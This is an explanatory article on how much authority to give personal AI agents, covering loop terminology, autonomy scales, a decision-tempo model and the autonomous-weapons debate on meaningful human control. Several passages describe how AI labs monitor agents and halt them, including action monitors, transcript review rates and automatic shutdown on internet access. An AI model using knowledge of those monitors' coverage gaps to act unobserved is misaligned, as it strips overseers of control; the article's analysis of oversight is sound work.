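# Human in, on or out of the loop: how much authority to give a personal AI agent

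## Levels of delegation to a personal AI agent

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, called its principal in law and economics, by doing things such as booking, buying, cancelling, complaining and negotiating. By late 2026 such agents were doing household chores. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (November 2026) describes an executive coach in San Francisco whose agent returned her online purchases, which got her $250 back, and booked an appointment with her electric company, which saved her about 40 minutes. An agent's authority to act without asking is separate from its ability to act. People usually describe that authority by saying that a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, phrases that became familiar in the debate on autonomous weapons.

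### One phone contract, run three ways

An agent's mandate is the set of goals, limits and permissions that its principal sets before it acts. For example, a customer whose $70-a-month phone contract is about to end might tell her agent to get the price down to $50 or less, keep her number, and sign for no longer than a year. The mandate also includes what she lets the agent do to achieve this, such as log in to her account, chat with the company's sales desk, or accept an offer.

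Suppose first that she must approve each message the agent drafts before it goes out. The company offers $55, the agent suggests a reply, and she reads it and taps yes. This arrangement is called a human in the loop because a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. If a better offer arrives while she is in a meeting, it waits until she comes out and may lapse.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In this example, the agent sends its own messages while she follows the chat on her phone, with a button to stop it. During the meeting, the negotiation now continues without her, and if the agent agrees to something she would have refused, she gets to the button too late.

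In the third arrangement, she gives the agent its instructions at breakfast and learns in the evening that she has a new contract at $48. Here the human is out of the loop, meaning that no one approves or watches the agent's actions as it takes them. She controls the agent only through the instructions she gave at breakfast.

A quick way to tell the three levels apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, the agent does not act. If she is on the loop, it acts, although she could have stopped it. If she is out of the loop, it acts with nobody there to stop it.

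The company then offers $40 a month but requires a two-year contract, which her instructions don't cover. The agent can decline the offer as outside its mandate, or it can escalate by referring the decision to her. An agent that escalates leaves its principal out of the loop for most of the job and brings her in for one or two decisions. Ideally, these are the consequential acts, meaning those that are costly, hard to reverse, or binding on the principal or others. Signing the contract is clearly consequential, unlike asking for a price list. Telling the company that she is thinking of leaving is harder to classify, because it costs nothing and binds nobody, but she can't take it back and it may change every later offer.

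Companies already sell something close to this example. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), the Grok Bot agent phones businesses for paying subscribers, works through the menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills, while its terms leave the user legally responsible for the calls. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (4 December 2026) reports on a calling feature for verified American users of Grok. The user must approve each call before it starts, then follows a live transcript and can join in or hang up. She is therefore in the loop for the decision to call and on the loop for everything the agent says during the call, including any renegotiation of a bill.

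Usage of these phrases varies. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines them much as above, but *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which the AI makes routine decisions and people are involved only in exceptions and high-risk cases. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that a person approves every action, or that a person is involved in only a few.

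### Older scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) studied how an operator and a computer could share control of remote undersea vehicles, and set out a scale of ten levels. The scale runs from the human doing the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. Levels five to seven resemble the human being in, on and out of the loop: at level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six the human has time to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports.

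A single ladder of delegation levels can't fully describe an agent, because the parts of a job can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and rated the automation of each part separately. On their model, the phone agent could collect and rank every tariff on the market without supervision, while the choice of tariff stayed entirely with the customer. They also argued that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. A customer who no longer haggles has to read transcripts of the agent's haggling instead, and she may be worse at that.

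Sheridan said in 2000 that readers had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected, but people have continued to devise such scales.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale based on the role left to the user, which writers on AI agents now often borrow. To hold everything else fixed, the paper uses the same imagined agent at every level, with the same model, the same tools (a browser, code execution, document writing) and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

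When the user is an operator, the agent leaves the planning to her. It suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks, and completes her code as she types. When she is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while she forms the hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent reaches a paywall, it tells her, and she decides whether the article is worth getting.

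A user who acts as a consultant no longer does part of the work. The agent leads, but it asks for her comments on its plan and later asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. An approver hears from the agent much less. It shows her the plan without waiting for her opinion, and contacts her only when it is stuck, for instance because it needs a password, or before an action that requires her consent. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the agent may ask a consultant what the final report should look like, but it asks an approver only for a yes or no to the bullet points it has already chosen.

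An observer simply receives the report. Whatever obstacles the agent met, it kept trying solutions or changed its approach until it had one.

Feng and colleagues do not build their levels on the loop positions, but each level has a nearest equivalent.

| Role of the user | What the user can still do | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plan and do the work; call on the agent or ignore it; accept or reject its suggestions | In the loop |
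| 2. Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, change the agent's work, take over at any time | In the loop for the plan; on the loop while the agent does its share |
| 3. Consultant | Comment on the plan, pause the agent, ask for changes, have steps run again; often no direct editing or takeover | On the loop, with a say over the plan beforehand |
| 4. Approver | Name in advance the acts that need consent; approve or reject those; supply passwords | In the loop for the named acts; out of it for many others |
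| 5. Observer | Read the activity logs; switch the agent off | On the loop if somebody is reading the logs; otherwise out of it |

The loop terms fit level four least well. It is the second-highest level of autonomy on the scale, although its name for the user, "approver", suggests a human in the loop. How much control the user has depends on which acts she has said need her approval. At this level, a phone customer who requires approval for "any message to the company" is in the loop for practically the whole negotiation, while one who requires it only for "any payment above $500" could find that the agent has signed the contract without her. Feng and colleagues list reliable recognition of consequential acts by an agent as an open problem.

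Level five is also awkward because the observer's off-switch shuts down all of the agent's activity, and she cannot send it a correction. The phone customer could end the negotiation but could not tell the agent to push for a shorter term. This is much less control than most people imagine when they hear that a human is supervising.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for organisations that want to rate the risk of agents they have built, uses both vocabularies. It counts levels one and two as low risk, three and four as medium, and five as high. A separate autonomy score is low if a human must approve every action, medium if the agent acts while a human can intervene, and high if nobody oversees it in real time. Together, the two ratings suggest that operators and collaborators are in the loop, consultants and approvers on it, and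 observers out of it. This works as a first sorting, but it puts an agent that cannot sign anything without consent in the same class as one that carries on unless somebody pauses it, because a loop position applies to a particular act, while a level in Feng's sense describes a whole way of working.

For Feng and colleagues, a "user" is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI. A principal is a person, so the two can differ when one agent delegates to another. If the phone agent calls on a second agent to compare network coverage, the first agent is the second one's user, but the customer is the principal of both.

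### The level is a setting

Feng and colleagues call autonomy "a deliberate design decision", distinct from capability. A model that could negotiate the contract alone may still have to ask before sending each message, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run unsupervised all day. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. Giving the phone agent a card number and a login increases its agency, while removing the confirmation screen increases its autonomy. Either change can be made without the other, and neither makes the model more capable.

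When SpaceXSI, the company that makes Grok Bot, first put the agent to work on its own customer support tickets, it restricted the agent to internal notes and required human approval for every write action, so that staff could check the agent's judgment before its actions affected customers (SpaceXSI, 2026). The company called this approach "crawl, walk, run".

An agent's ability and its autonomy are not completely separate, because ability affects how much autonomy it is wise to give. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels also depends on ability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If it reaches the pass mark on all of them, it counts as level five; if not, the evaluator adds user involvement step by step until it passes. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs. A customer could still require an agent that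 passed at level five to ask before every message, and her setting, not the test result, determines who approves the contract.

People don't always know which level of delegation is in force. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

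A user can give an agent different levels of authority in different areas. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) expect users of personal agents to move from in the loop to on the loop and then out of it, one area of their affairs at a time. They hold that the user should be able to revise the goals or withdraw the delegation at any stage. In one of their examples, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user has promised to attend. The agent may look for a later departure by itself, but if neither commitment can move, it brings the conflict back to the user. They report a similar division in products already on the market, such as Meta's agent, Muse, which pursues goals through a browser and connected applications but asks permission for actions like sending a message or making a purchase. The phone customer could likewise let her agent compare tariffs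 unwatched, follow the chat when she has time, and do the signing herself.

### Keeping pace with organisations

That last arrangement would probably suit most customers if the phone company employed only people, and an occasional delay would do little harm. But companies have agents too. Mobile News' *Telco consultancy's AI agent may pre-empt customer defections* (September 2026) describes a tool on trial at one network. The tool analyses business customers' data every day, helps the network identify those at risk of leaving, and can draft messages to them. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five agents at SpaceXSI that each run an entire accounting job, such as billing or collecting payments, and involve a person only when the work needs human judgment or approval. The company's support operation took on 175 per cent more tickets without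 hiring anyone.

An organisation like this can write one mandate, apply it to thousands of cases, and pay staff to answer whatever its agents escalate. The customer has one contract to renegotiate, and every question her agent asks comes to her, even when she is at work or asleep. To get fewer questions, she has to give the agent more authority, and under terms like Grok Bot's she stays responsible for what it does with that authority.

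How much authority must a personal agent hold to keep pace with organisations that run AI centrally, and what does the principal give up by granting it? One answer is that she should keep approving each consequential act and accept the delay. A second is that she should supervise by exception, and a third is that she should let the agent act alone under a mandate. A fourth is that no amount of authority will let individuals keep up, and that the rules that reward speed should change instead.

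## How much authority speed requires

If a customer's agent falls behind the phone company's, the customer can switch to a faster agent, answer the agent's questions sooner, or let it ask fewer questions. Only the last option gives the agent more authority. The simple arithmetic model below, which is original to this reference, illustrates how much more it would need. The numbers in the model are assumptions.

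### A model of decision tempo

Decision tempo is how fast a party completes a chain of decisions in which each depends on the one before. Haggling is such a chain, since the agent can't reply to an offer until the company has made it. Comparing twenty tariffs is not a chain of this kind, because the agent can look at them in any order or all at once.

Suppose the agent needs t seconds for each decision and refers a share p of its decisions to its principal. Her answer time, w, runs from the moment the agent asks to the moment she decides, so it includes the time the question sits unread on her phone, which is usually most of it. Every decision takes t seconds and a share p of them take another w, so the average decision takes:

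t + p·w

An unsupervised rival with an equally fast agent takes t. If the customer will accept taking up to K times as long as the rival, t + p·w can be no more than K·t, and therefore:

p ≤ (K − 1)·t / w

Say the agent takes 10 seconds per decision, she answers in 30 minutes on average, and she will settle for half the rival's pace (K = 2). The agent can then refer about one decision in 180 to her, because 180 decisions take half an hour and waiting for her answer adds another half hour. If each decision takes 10 minutes, perhaps because the agent has a long document to read, it can refer one in three, since three decisions take half an hour.

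The table gives the share of decisions that an agent can refer while keeping at least half the pace of an unsupervised rival.

| Agent's time per decision | She answers in 1 minute | She answers in 30 minutes | She answers in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 in 6 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 2,880 |
| 1 minute | Every decision | 1 in 30 | 1 in 480 |
| 10 minutes | Every decision | 1 in 3 | 1 in 48 |

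As agents get faster, a user has to give hers more authority just to keep the same pace relative to a rival. If both sides' agents speed up from 10 seconds per decision to 1 second and she still takes half an hour to answer, her agent can refer only one decision in 1,800 to her, down from one in 180. If she instead accepted a tenth of the rival's pace, the original 10-second agent could refer one decision in 20.

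Her average answer time may be longer than she thinks, because a few questions that arrive at the wrong time of day can account for most of the waiting. If she answers nine questions out of ten in five minutes each, but the tenth arrives at bedtime and waits eight hours, the average is over 52 minutes.

### The limit set by attention

An agent's question delays the task and takes up its user's time, because she has to read it and think. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and each takes her 30 seconds to review. Reviewing them all would take more than 16 hours. If she can spare half an hour, she can review 60, or 3 per cent.

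In the 10-second chain this limit hardly matters, because tempo already limits her to about 11 questions a day. Attention becomes the tighter limit if she answers within about five and a half minutes, or if the agent is running many unrelated errands and a question about one doesn't hold up the others. The two limits also conflict. To answer 60 questions promptly, she has to accept an interruption about every 16 minutes of her waking day. If she saves them for a half hour in the evening, she uses no more attention, but her answer time stretches to hours.

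Managers of people have the same difficulty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. The paper calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. It gives no number, and notes that in human organisations the right span varies with the goal and the field. The 30 seconds assumed here would be too long for a price lookup and far too short for a lease. At two minutes per review, she gets through 15 a day, which is less than 1 per cent.

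So it matters which decisions reach her. In uncertain situations, Tomašev and colleagues favour bringing a person in when needed over fixed checkpoints. A checkpoint at every tenth message would use up the phone customer's half hour on pleasantries. But bringing a person in when needed relies on the agent to recognise the need, an ability that Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

### A veto window

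She can shorten the wait with a veto window, in which the agent announces what it is about to do, waits a fixed time, and goes ahead unless she objects. This puts her on the loop, with time to use the stop button. If 1 per cent of acts wait ten minutes each, the average decision time rises from 10 seconds to 16. If the same acts needed her approval, and each approval took half an hour, the average would be 28 seconds. The window also limits the delay, so an act that comes up at bedtime waits ten minutes instead of all night.

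She gives up some of the protection, because someone who takes half an hour on average to answer will often miss a ten-minute window. If her answer times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption for waiting times, she will respond in time to about 28 per cent of the announcements. Lengthening the window to half an hour raises that to 63 per cent, but it also brings the average time per decision back to 28 seconds.

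The calculation also assumes that only about 1 per cent of acts are delayed. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on acts that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email. Including email is awkward for a personal agent, because much of its work is sending messages to outsiders. If every message to the phone company had to wait ten minutes, a negotiation of twelve messages would take about two hours instead of two minutes. She would have to reserve the ten-minute window for messages that commit her to something or disclose something she can't take back.

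### Organisations escalate too

The unsupervised rival is a useful benchmark but not a typical one, since even SpaceXSI's accounting agents refer some decisions to people. Suppose that a phone company and its customer use the same AI, which takes 10 seconds per decision, and that both agents refer 5 per cent of their decisions to a person. The company has a staffed desk that answers in 60 seconds, so its agent averages 10 + 0.05 × 60, or 13 seconds per decision. The customer takes half an hour to answer, so her agent averages 10 + 0.05 × 1,800, or 100 seconds.

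She takes almost eight times as long as the company, entirely because she is slower to answer her agent. Her AI is as good as the company's and refers decisions no more often. An agent ten times faster would only bring her down to 91 seconds. She would match the company if she could answer in a minute. Otherwise, her agent would have to refer only one decision in 600 to her, a thirtieth of the company's rate, because she takes thirty times as long to answer.

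### How AI laboratories keep people involved

The leading AI laboratories have not removed people from their work, though they have the best agents and strong commercial reasons to hurry. If working fast required removing people, they should have done so first. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of its AI research and development but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported Google DeepMind's figure that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

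According to newer OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

The laboratories measure these rates of human involvement in units much larger than a single decision, so the rates can be compatible with an allowance of one decision in 180. A single code change may contain hundreds of an agent's small decisions. If every job consists of three hours of agent work followed by a half-hour wait for a person, each job takes only 17 per cent longer than it would without the wait. This is probably how Google can review so much code and still work quickly. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new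 code* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code and that human developers then review it. Agents and developers together completed one complex migration six times faster than a year earlier.

InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) reports that the model Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended for 11 hours and produced two optimisations that Google accepted, one of which cut the kit's cold-start import time by 21 per cent. At 10 seconds per decision, an agent could make almost 4,000 decisions in that time, and a person who judged only the finished work would delay none of them. The phone customer can work the same way by having her agent gather offers overnight and choosing one at breakfast, if the offers are still available then.

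Some checks have to come before the agent acts, and for these Anthropic relies heavily on software. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of the company's research that AI does and how well people can oversee it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the figures. An automatic monitor examines agents' actions before they take them, and in August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions. At 30 seconds each, people would have needed over eight million hours to review that many, the work of about 52,000 full-time staff. A separate system checks what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers read the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. These figures don't show how many bad actions the monitors miss,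 but they do show that even a rich company doesn't have enough people to review everything its agents do.

By the same account, Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person only supervises. Claude did none of the work Anthropic measured fully autonomously. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact share.

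Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Google DeepMind has also given agents control of part of its computing power. The agents decide which experiments to run with it, though the company has not disclosed how large their share is. A computing budget like this works as a mandate because people set the total and the agents don't have to ask about each experiment.

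Stopping an agent quickly helps only if someone notices in time that it needs stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safeguard that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, a figure also given in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent that takes 10 seconds per decision can make three more decisions in that time, but if the person on watch took ten minutes to notice the problem and give the order, the agent would already have made 60. For the most urgent case, OpenAI uses software that automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

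It is less certain whether all this has made the laboratories faster overall. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusual access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. Google's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that by late November the head of Google DeepMind was attributing better models and faster releases to AI's help in building its successors, while insisting that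 people would keep overseeing the process.

Speeding up one part of a job rarely speeds up the whole by as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that doubling the pace of AI progress would require the labour involved, done one step after another, to go about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up needed was much higher. On either estimate, a laboratory with very fast agents can still spend most of its time on other things, just as a person with a fast agent can still spend most of their time waiting for a landlord to reply.

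### When tempo matters less

In the model, the other side replies instantly. If the phone company's sales desk takes five minutes over each message, a round takes over five minutes even when nobody supervises the customer's agent. She can then let the agent refer about one message in six to her and still keep half that pace. A landlord who takes two days to reply leaves her time to approve every message.

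The model also doesn't apply to independent tasks, because an agent can work on one while another waits. In a Google demonstration described by Latent Space, 93 sub-agents built a working operating system in 12 hours, making more than 15,000 requests to an AI model. Together they made a request about every three seconds, but each sub-agent made one only every four and a half minutes on average. A customer whose agent is handling a refund, a dental appointment and an insurance claim can be slow to answer a question about one without delaying the others. She is then limited by how many questions she can handle in a day.

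Errors made quickly still take time to repair. Google Cloud's (2025) research on software teams found that AI speeds up development, but that a greater volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack strong automated testing and quick feedback. The same effect can slow the unsupervised rival. If one in 100 of its decisions is wrong and takes half an hour to put right, its average time per decision rises from 10 seconds to 28. A customer who refers exactly those decisions, and gets them right, also averages 28 seconds.

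That comparison is biased in her favour, since it assumes that the agent knows which decisions to refer to her and that she catches every mistake. Under the same assumptions, asking her saves time when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time needed to repair it, exceeds the time she takes to answer. If getting out of the wrong phone contract would take ten hours, a question that takes her half an hour to answer is worth asking once the chance of error passes 5 per cent. Time is the wrong measure for an act she can't undo. An agent left alone for long stretches may also drift from what she wants, which is a separate reason to check on it.

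### Which everyday decisions are races

If a flash sale of 200 pairs of discounted headphones starts at noon and sells out in two minutes, a buyer who takes half an hour to approve the purchase will miss it. Her agent has to be able to buy without asking, but it needs very little authority to do that. She can limit it to one purchase of a named model for no more than $150. If the shop accepts returns, she can correct a mistake by mailing the headphones back.

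She usually has time to consider a job offer. If she has a week to reply, an employer whose software answers in one second gains nothing from that speed while the deadline stands. Accepting an offer is among the most consequential things an agent could do, and whether it is the right choice depends on what she wants from her life. The agent can compare salaries and draft questions about the pension, and she can approve every message before it is sent.

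Speed matters more for some rental tasks than for others. Renewing a lease with her present landlord may take six rounds over a month, and a half-hour delay in each round adds only three hours, which nobody will notice. When she is looking for a flat in a crowded city, the first suitable applicant may get it, and other applicants may also have agents watching the listings. She could let her agent send enquiries and book viewings alone, because minutes count in those steps and she can cancel a viewing. She would still sign the lease herself, or set a veto window if she expects to be near her phone.

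How quickly the phone contract must be negotiated depends on how long the company leaves its offers open. Twelve messages at half an hour each take six hours, which is fine if the $48 offer stands until the end of the month but too slow if it lapses when the chat closes. A rule that kept every such offer open for a day would remove the need to hurry.

In a public consultation, where a government invites comments on a proposed policy, a response sent in the first hour normally counts for no more than one sent on the last afternoon. An organisation might use AI to submit thousands of responses, but its advantage would come from volume, and the customer couldn't offset it by letting her agent reply without asking her. The officials want to know what she thinks, so she may as well take the twelve weeks allowed.

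## Meaningful human control in the debate on autonomous weapons

Long before anyone had a personal agent, armed forces had to decide how much a weapon may do without asking, because a ship's crew that answers too late may lose the ship. Their debate produced the standard of meaningful human control, which holds that human control over a machine must be real and not nominal.

### How the loop terms entered policy

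The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047* (2009) predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out. *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used these terms to classify weapons, with much the same meanings they have for personal agents.

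*Losing Humanity*, which did much to popularise the terms in, on and out of the loop, called on states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It included in this class weapons with the human out of the loop and those with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. The report therefore already treated a supervisor's presence as weak evidence of control.

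Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

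The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and extended the exemption to supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, and that the government had published no new version by late September.

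American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, situations, and even functions of the same weapon. On their account, a commander exercises judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and nobody has to guide each shot. A principal does something similar when she sets a mandate.

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In a paper of April 2013, Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what that control consisted of, and it called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. In a 2016 briefing for the organisation, Roff and Moyes began with two judgments they expected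 most people to share: that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. They thought meaningful control requires predictable technology, accurate information, time to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

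States could support the phrase "meaningful human control" before agreeing on what it meant, which helped it spread but also drew the main objection to it. The United States argued that "control" wrongly suggests operation by hand. The choice between "control" and "judgment" matters in practice. A commander who orders a missile battery to defend a town overnight has exercised judgment, but she may have no control over which objects it fires at once it is running.

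Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that a strict definition could rule out weapons that armies have used for generations. For example, a gunner who shells a position behind a hill does not know exactly what the shell will hit. They proposed a more modest test, in which the person makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, knows enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and has been trained to use the weapon, which has been properly tested. Article 36 accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" might serve as well as "meaningful", since states must still specify what they require whichever word they choose. But the wording was still disputed in March 2026, when the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

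### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing definition. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would have braked for a child controls her driving even on an empty street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

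Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a tank unless civilians are near it. Her weapon tracks this reason only if it would hold fire when civilians are near. A weapon that recognises tanks perfectly but cannot detect civilians fails this condition, even when no civilians are there.

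Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, someone can be responsible for a machine's act because of a decision they made hours or years earlier.

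These conditions explain why a person can press the button without having meaningful control. An officer might see a red symbol on a screen and have ten seconds to approve a launch. The missile cannot launch without her approval, but she has only the symbol to go on, so she would approve whether the object was an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. That difference matters enormously to her but doesn't affect what happens, so the tracking condition isn't met. If nobody has told her how often the symbol is wrong, she doesn't meet the tracing condition either.

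They also explain how control can exist with nobody present. Suppose the officer has tested a battery thoroughly and knows its error rate. She sets it to fire only at objects on a rocket's path, inside an area closed to aircraft, and to shut down at dawn. She accepts responsibility for the result and goes to bed. If an aeroplane strays into the area, the battery holds its fire, as she would want. Her control now depends on whether the tests were good and whether conditions overnight stay close to those she planned for.

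An agent that turns down every contract longer than a year acts on the phone customer's reasons even while she is in a meeting. But if she taps yes to a summary that leaves out the two-year term, she has approved the contract without controlling the decision. Writers on AI agents have since taken up both conditions for this reason.

The account does not specify whose reasons count. A driver may want to reach work quickly while her city wants cars to go slowly past schools, and an automated car cannot satisfy both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later ordered such reasons by their distance from the act, from the driver's immediate intention to the general aims of a society, but this ordering does not determine which should take priority. A personal agent has an easier task because it mainly serves one person, though that person's own aims may conflict, such as wanting both a low price and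 the freedom to leave.

Tracking is also difficult to verify because it concerns what a system would do in situations that have not yet arisen, and testers can try only some of them. A government could abuse the account by arguing that careful engineering years ago amounts to control over today's attack. Article 36 guards against this by insisting on control over individual attacks, but this also rules out some arrangements that would satisfy both conditions.

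### Seconds to fire

The military argument that human approval takes too long is strongest at sea. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, skimming the waves at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits, or about 28 if the missile is three times as fast. A gun that can hit the missile only in the last kilometre and a half, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, has five seconds at the slower speed and less than two at the faster. No one can review a target in that time, so navies let these guns select and fire at incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

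Autonomy is fairly easy to defend in this setting, because the targets are unmanned and behave distinctively, and waiting for approval could kill the crew. The directive exempts much the same uses. *Losing Humanity* nevertheless treated such systems as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons, and the case of one air-defence system in 2003 shows why supervision only partly reassured the report's readers.

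The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

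In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment, which probably had a fault, and got no reply. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

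A person had therefore approved the launch. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The crew had learned to act quickly to protect against missiles, and by doing so here they lost their best chance of noticing the mistake.

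In White's case, the human decision that led to the launch was an order that everyone took for preparation. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that someone had to make them ready before they could fire. On 2 April a false ballistic-missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

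In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 war, Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that misread just one friendly sortie in 10,000 would have made about four mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

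Increasing oversight takes more than putting more people at consoles. The psychologist John Hawley, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poorly suited to watching an automated system for hours and then making a critical judgment in seconds. He thought crews needed enough expertise to question the machine, which routine drills did not give them. Two shootings are too few to establish how often supervision fails, but the inquiries explain in detail how it failed in these cases. The software did not distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles, and the people who might have corrected the error saw the software's classification on their screens.

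### What states have agreed

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. By December 2025 the group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the two sides' preferred terms. It proposed five measures, most of which take effect before an attack. The table pairs each with a rough equivalent for the phone customer.

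| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Rough equivalent for a phone agent |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | A named person answers for the agent's acts |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Deal only with this company, until Friday, and accept one offer at most |
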